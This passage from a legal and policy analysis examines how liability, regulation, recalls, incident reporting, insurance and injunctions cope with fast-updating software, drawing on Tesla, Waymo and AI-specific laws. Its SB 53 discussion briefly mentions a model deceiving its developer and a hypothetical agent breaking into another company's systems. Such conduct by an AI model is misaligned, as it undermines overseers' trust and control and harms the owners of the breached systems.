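Regulators can go further and require a company to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed from users' photos, as well as some of the photos. If it had deleted only the photos, it would have kept much of the benefit of the data.

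Ordering a company to delete a model is a suitable remedy if the company built it from data it should never have used, but a poor one if the model made bad decisions, because its replacement may make the same ones. Investigators would also lose the version they need to rerun, unless the court had someone keep a sealed copy. The order would not remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

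### Liability after harm or regulation before it

Courts usually act after harm has occurred, while a regulator can set requirements beforehand. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that help decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to administer. Liability works better when firms understand their risks best and when lawsuits are rare enough to keep the total cost low. Regulation works better when a firm could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

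A simple calculation shows why the chance of a lawsuit and the ability to pay matter. Let *H* be the harm that a precaution would prevent, *W* the firm's wealth and *q* the chance that the firm has to pay for the harm. A firm that cares only about money takes a precaution costing *c* if

*c* < *q* × min(*H*, *W*).

Suppose a €200,000 test would prevent €1 million of harm. A wealthy firm that is certain to face a claim will run the test. If the chance of a claim is only one in ten, the firm expects to pay €100,000 and saves money by skipping the test. It also saves money if a claim is certain but the firm owns only €150,000.

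The table applies Shavell's conditions to a fast system and a slow one.

| Condition | Driverless taxis | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The company knows its software and its cars' driving records best | The seller knows the software, but employers know whom they hired, so a regulator could learn more by combining their data |
| Ability to pay | A large company can pay for a crash, but a start-up may be unable to pay for a fault in its whole fleet | Each claim is small, but claims from every employer's applicants could exceed the seller's assets |
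| Chance of a lawsuit | High after a serious injury, close to zero after a near miss | Low, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them |
| Administrative cost | Courts deal only with actual crashes, while a regulator might have to test every update | Every lawsuit needs its own statistical evidence, which a regulator could gather once |

Liability works reasonably well for taxi crashes and poorly for hiring software, and speed is only part of the reason. Slow harm weakens liability mainly because people don't notice the harm and so don't sue. Fast harm weakens liability when losses exceed the firm's wealth before anyone can stop the system.

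In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator who lacks information will set some requirements too high and others too low, while liability gives firms too little incentive to take care if they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

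Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, describes why AI pushes lawmakers towards regulation. AI's harms are difficult to litigate because they often affect society as a whole, may be hard to trace to a cause, and may so far be only risks of future injury. But Kaminski objects that such regulation tends to assume that people should use the technology and only need to improve it. In Robodebt, for example, a regulator that had asked for more accurate averaging would have missed the more basic problem that the department had no legal basis for demanding repayment on averages alone.

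### A billion decisions before the ruling

Suppose a system makes one million decisions a day, its developer updates it every month, and a court rules on a harmful decision three years after it was made. By then the system has made about 1.1 billion more decisions and been updated 36 times. If one in 10,000 of those decisions contained the same error, the system has repeated it about 110,000 times. If an update has already removed the error, the court is ruling on a version that is no longer in use.

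A company may also change its system during an investigation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated a Tesla feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. Electrek reports that Tesla sent out six updates, the last in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the updates improved the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, and the car's response to moving objects such as gates. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were few and minor, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. The public got better software without a long dispute, but no ruling set a minimum standard for future updates.

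Courts can best address this problem by writing orders about what the system does instead of about a particular version. An order to withdraw version 14 of the hospital's dosing software has no effect once version 50 is running, whereas an order that no version may exceed a stated dose for the patient's weight without a pharmacist's approval continues to apply. The court could also require the manufacturer to test every new version on the patient's case, and on similar cases, before releasing it. Like the advance change plans for medical software, this requirement would set the test before anyone is in a hurry to pass it.

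A US injunction must describe the required or forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so a judge cannot simply order the manufacturer to calculate doses safely. But if the order lists specific test cases, a new version of the software may pass them all and still fail on one that nobody thought to list, so someone must have the power to add cases later.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A software recall can reach a whole fleet within months, but finding out whether it worked may take much longer. Tesla's December 2023 recall followed an investigation of Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but relies on the driver to supervise it.

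NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) analysed 956 crashes. Investigators excluded 489, for reasons such as insufficient data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off. The other 467 consisted of 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften, 145 crashes in which cars left slippery roads, and 111 in which cars left the road after drivers accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The investigators concluded that Autopilot encouraged more trust than its weak checks on drivers' attention justified.

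Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars. The remedy included larger warnings on some models, closer monitoring just after a driver switched Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90 per cent of the cars had the remedy by the end of March 2024 and 98.8 per cent by the end of 2025.

In April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. It explained its concerns in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). One part of the remedy made it more obvious when the automatic steering had switched off, but owners of recalled cars had to turn this option on and could turn it off again, even while driving. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers could find no change in when the warnings began. Cars with the remedy had already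 been in 20 crashes, which included all three of the earlier categories. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce skidding and collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) why these were not part of the recall.

The 20 crashes alone do not show that the recall failed, because the remedy might have prevented many more. To compare crash rates, NHTSA asked Tesla how far cars with and without the remedy had driven each week with Autopilot on. The opt-in setting is stronger evidence of a weakness, because it cannot help drivers who never turn it on.

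The recall may also have addressed the wrong problem. Fortune (2024) quoted Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, as saying that a driver can watch the road and still be "a million miles away in your head". If Cummings is right, better monitoring will help less than Tesla hoped, because the system still relies on a person to supervise it. CBT News reported that Autopilot was still under investigation when NHTSA opened a separate case in October 2025, about 18 months after the inquiry into the remedy began.

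### When a fix leaves other causes in place

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, repaired a narrower fault much faster. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had long designed its cars to avoid blocking buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

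The first known case of the fault was on 22 September. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after that case. It filed the recall in December, after the updates were complete. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a school bus for a different reason, a remote worker's mistake. According to a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update had changed how the software weighed stopping against getting out of the way, but it could not correct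 a person's wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo's software update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo points out that an inquiry is not a finding and says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

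The fact that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the inquiry. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following year, 60 per cent came after the update, even though the monthly rate fell by about three-quarters. The update could have fixed the intended fault while other causes remained.

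Regulators can guard against this by defining a remedy as successful when it ends the harm. The standard "the car no longer passes a bus with its stop arm out" covers the January incident, while "the car no longer gives priority to getting out of the way" does not. The first standard gives investigators something definite to measure in a follow-up inquiry like NHTSA's.

### Problems with many sides

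The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts are badly suited to problems he called polycentric. He compared such a problem to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. One of his examples was a collector who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. Giving one museum a particular painting changes which of the others each museum most wants. In larger problems of this kind, a court cannot hear from everyone its decision will affect.

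Waymo's school-bus fault was a little like this, because it came from a conflict between two sensible aims. A judge who heard only from parents might order cars to stay still whenever a bus stops. The stopped cars might then block ambulances, whose crews would not have been in court to object.

Fuller accepted that this was a matter of degree, since almost every dispute has some effect on outsiders. His argument is much stronger against a court that tries to redesign a benefits formula, where paying one group more may mean paying another less, than against one that awards damages for a single crash. A court can avoid some of this problem by declaring what is unlawful and leaving the redesign to an agency that must consult the public. In a supervised settlement, it can set the goal and let a monitor adjust the method after hearing from the people affected.

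### Incident reports

A lawsuit can establish that a system failed in a certain way, but not how often it fails that way. Cases that reach court are also unusual, since they tend to involve serious injuries, surviving evidence and claimants who can find a lawyer. Incident reports cover events whether or not anyone sues.

Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes if a driver-assistance or automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had switched itself off a second before impact. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than a kilometre in 30 seconds, so the reports also include some crashes unrelated to the system. NHTSA used the same window when it asked Tesla about crashes after the Autopilot recall.

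Combining reports can reveal a pattern that no single court would see. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's more advanced driving software after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The number of crashes later reached nine, one of them fatal, and NHTSA moved the investigation to a later stage. The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal.

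The reports are useful only if they arrive in time. Hawkins writes that companies had one or five days to report a crash, but that Tesla sent some reports several months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If software changes every month, a report that is four months late describes a version that is four updates old.

The EU and California have created similar duties for AI. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, and California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

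| | US crash-reporting order | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | Certain crashes with the system on in the previous 30 seconds | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
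| Who receives the report | NHTSA | The national market surveillance authority | The state Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | One or five days for serious crashes | Generally 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This helps preserve the version that caused the harm, and the provider can still make an urgent repair once it has reported. The article will probably have little effect until the Act's postponed rules on high-risk systems apply.

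Most of SB 53's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, so a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year. The summaries should show which kinds of incident are becoming more common, but not which developer is responsible.

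All three duties depend on someone noticing an event, which is a weakness when a breach of fundamental rights builds up over years.

### Hindsight

Once people know that something happened, they tend to think it was predictable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in experiments published in 1975. Participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the effect persisted.

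Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias on a legal question in 1995. They asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 per cent said it should. They told another group that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of that group found the city negligent. Both groups had the same information about the risk.

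Hindsight makes Knight Capital's 97 warning emails look impossible to miss. To judge the staff fairly, a court would need to know how many similar emails they received on mornings when nothing went wrong. If they usually received 100, the warning would have been hard to spot, but if they usually received none, ignoring it was much less excusable.

Logs and pooled incident reports can help a judge compare an accident with the occasions on which the same warning led to no harm. If an existing standard required a test before an update's release, the judge can ask whether the firm ran it, and does not have to guess how likely the accident seemed before it happened.

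### Defendants who cannot pay

A fast system lets a small firm cause more harm than it could pay for. Shavell calls this the "judgment-proof problem", in which the threat of damages no longer deters a party with nothing more to lose. Even Knight, a large firm, needed $400 million from investors within days to survive its losses.

The usual way to make compensation more certain is to require insurance, as with ordinary cars. California requires companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages before it lets them run driverless cars on public roads. If insurers charge risky firms more, those firms also have a reason to take care before any court has ruled.

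Insurance works less well for software that changes quickly. Insurers set prices largely from past claims, which may concern versions that no longer exist. They also rely on accidents being mostly independent. An insurer that covers 4,000 human drivers can assume that they will not all make the same mistake on the same morning, but 4,000 cars with the same faulty update might. Insurers are likely to respond by capping what they will pay, which leaves harm above the cap uncompensated unless the insured firm can pay for it.

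### Orders before the final ruling

Neither damages nor insurance can bring back someone who has died or make leaked medical records private again. To prevent such harm, a court has to act before it decides the case. A US judge asked for a preliminary injunction considers whether the claimant will probably win, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, how the order would affect each side, and what the public interest requires.

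For the system that makes a million decisions a day, an order after 30 days would come after 30 million decisions instead of 1.1 billion. But the judge would have much less evidence and might stop a system that later turned out to be lawful. US courts therefore usually require a private claimant to provide security for the defendant's possible losses, which someone suing over a wrongly calculated benefit could seldom afford.

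A regulator with licensing powers can avoid much of this. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV added a restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. The DMV called the cars' repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

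The DMV could act before anyone was injured. Its restriction applies to whatever software Waymo runs and lasts until the company shows that it has corrected the problem, whereas in a lawsuit the injured person would normally have to prove that the cars were unsafe. Waymo went further than the order by pausing freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including three outside California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*.

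Acting quickly did not give Waymo a lasting solution. The company had already stopped using freeways in May, after similar incidents, and returned in July with software that it said handled construction zones better. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late November Waymo had recalled 4,488 cars after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, but had no final fix. Suspending freeway trips protects road workers in the meantime, but it slows passengers' journeys, and some may drive themselves instead and crash.

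The table shows how much a system that makes a million decisions a day and is updated monthly would do in the time each response took. The freeway figure is an upper limit, counted from the beginning of July.

| Response | Counted from | Time taken | Decisions | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's school-bus update | The first known case | 56 days | 56 million | 1 |
| California's freeway order | Waymo's return to freeways | At most 133 days | 133 million | 4 |
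| Tesla's Autopilot recall | The start of NHTSA's in-depth analysis in June 2022 | 18 months | 552 million | 18 |
| The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* | The crash | 6 years and 3 months | 2.3 billion | 75 |

Of these responses, only the verdict compensated anyone. The company that controlled the software acted fastest, but it decided how narrowly to define the fault. California could act within months because Waymo needs the state's permission to drive. Hiring tools, pricing programs and most AI agents need no such permit, so a regulator that wanted to suspend one would usually have to find another legal power or persuade a court.
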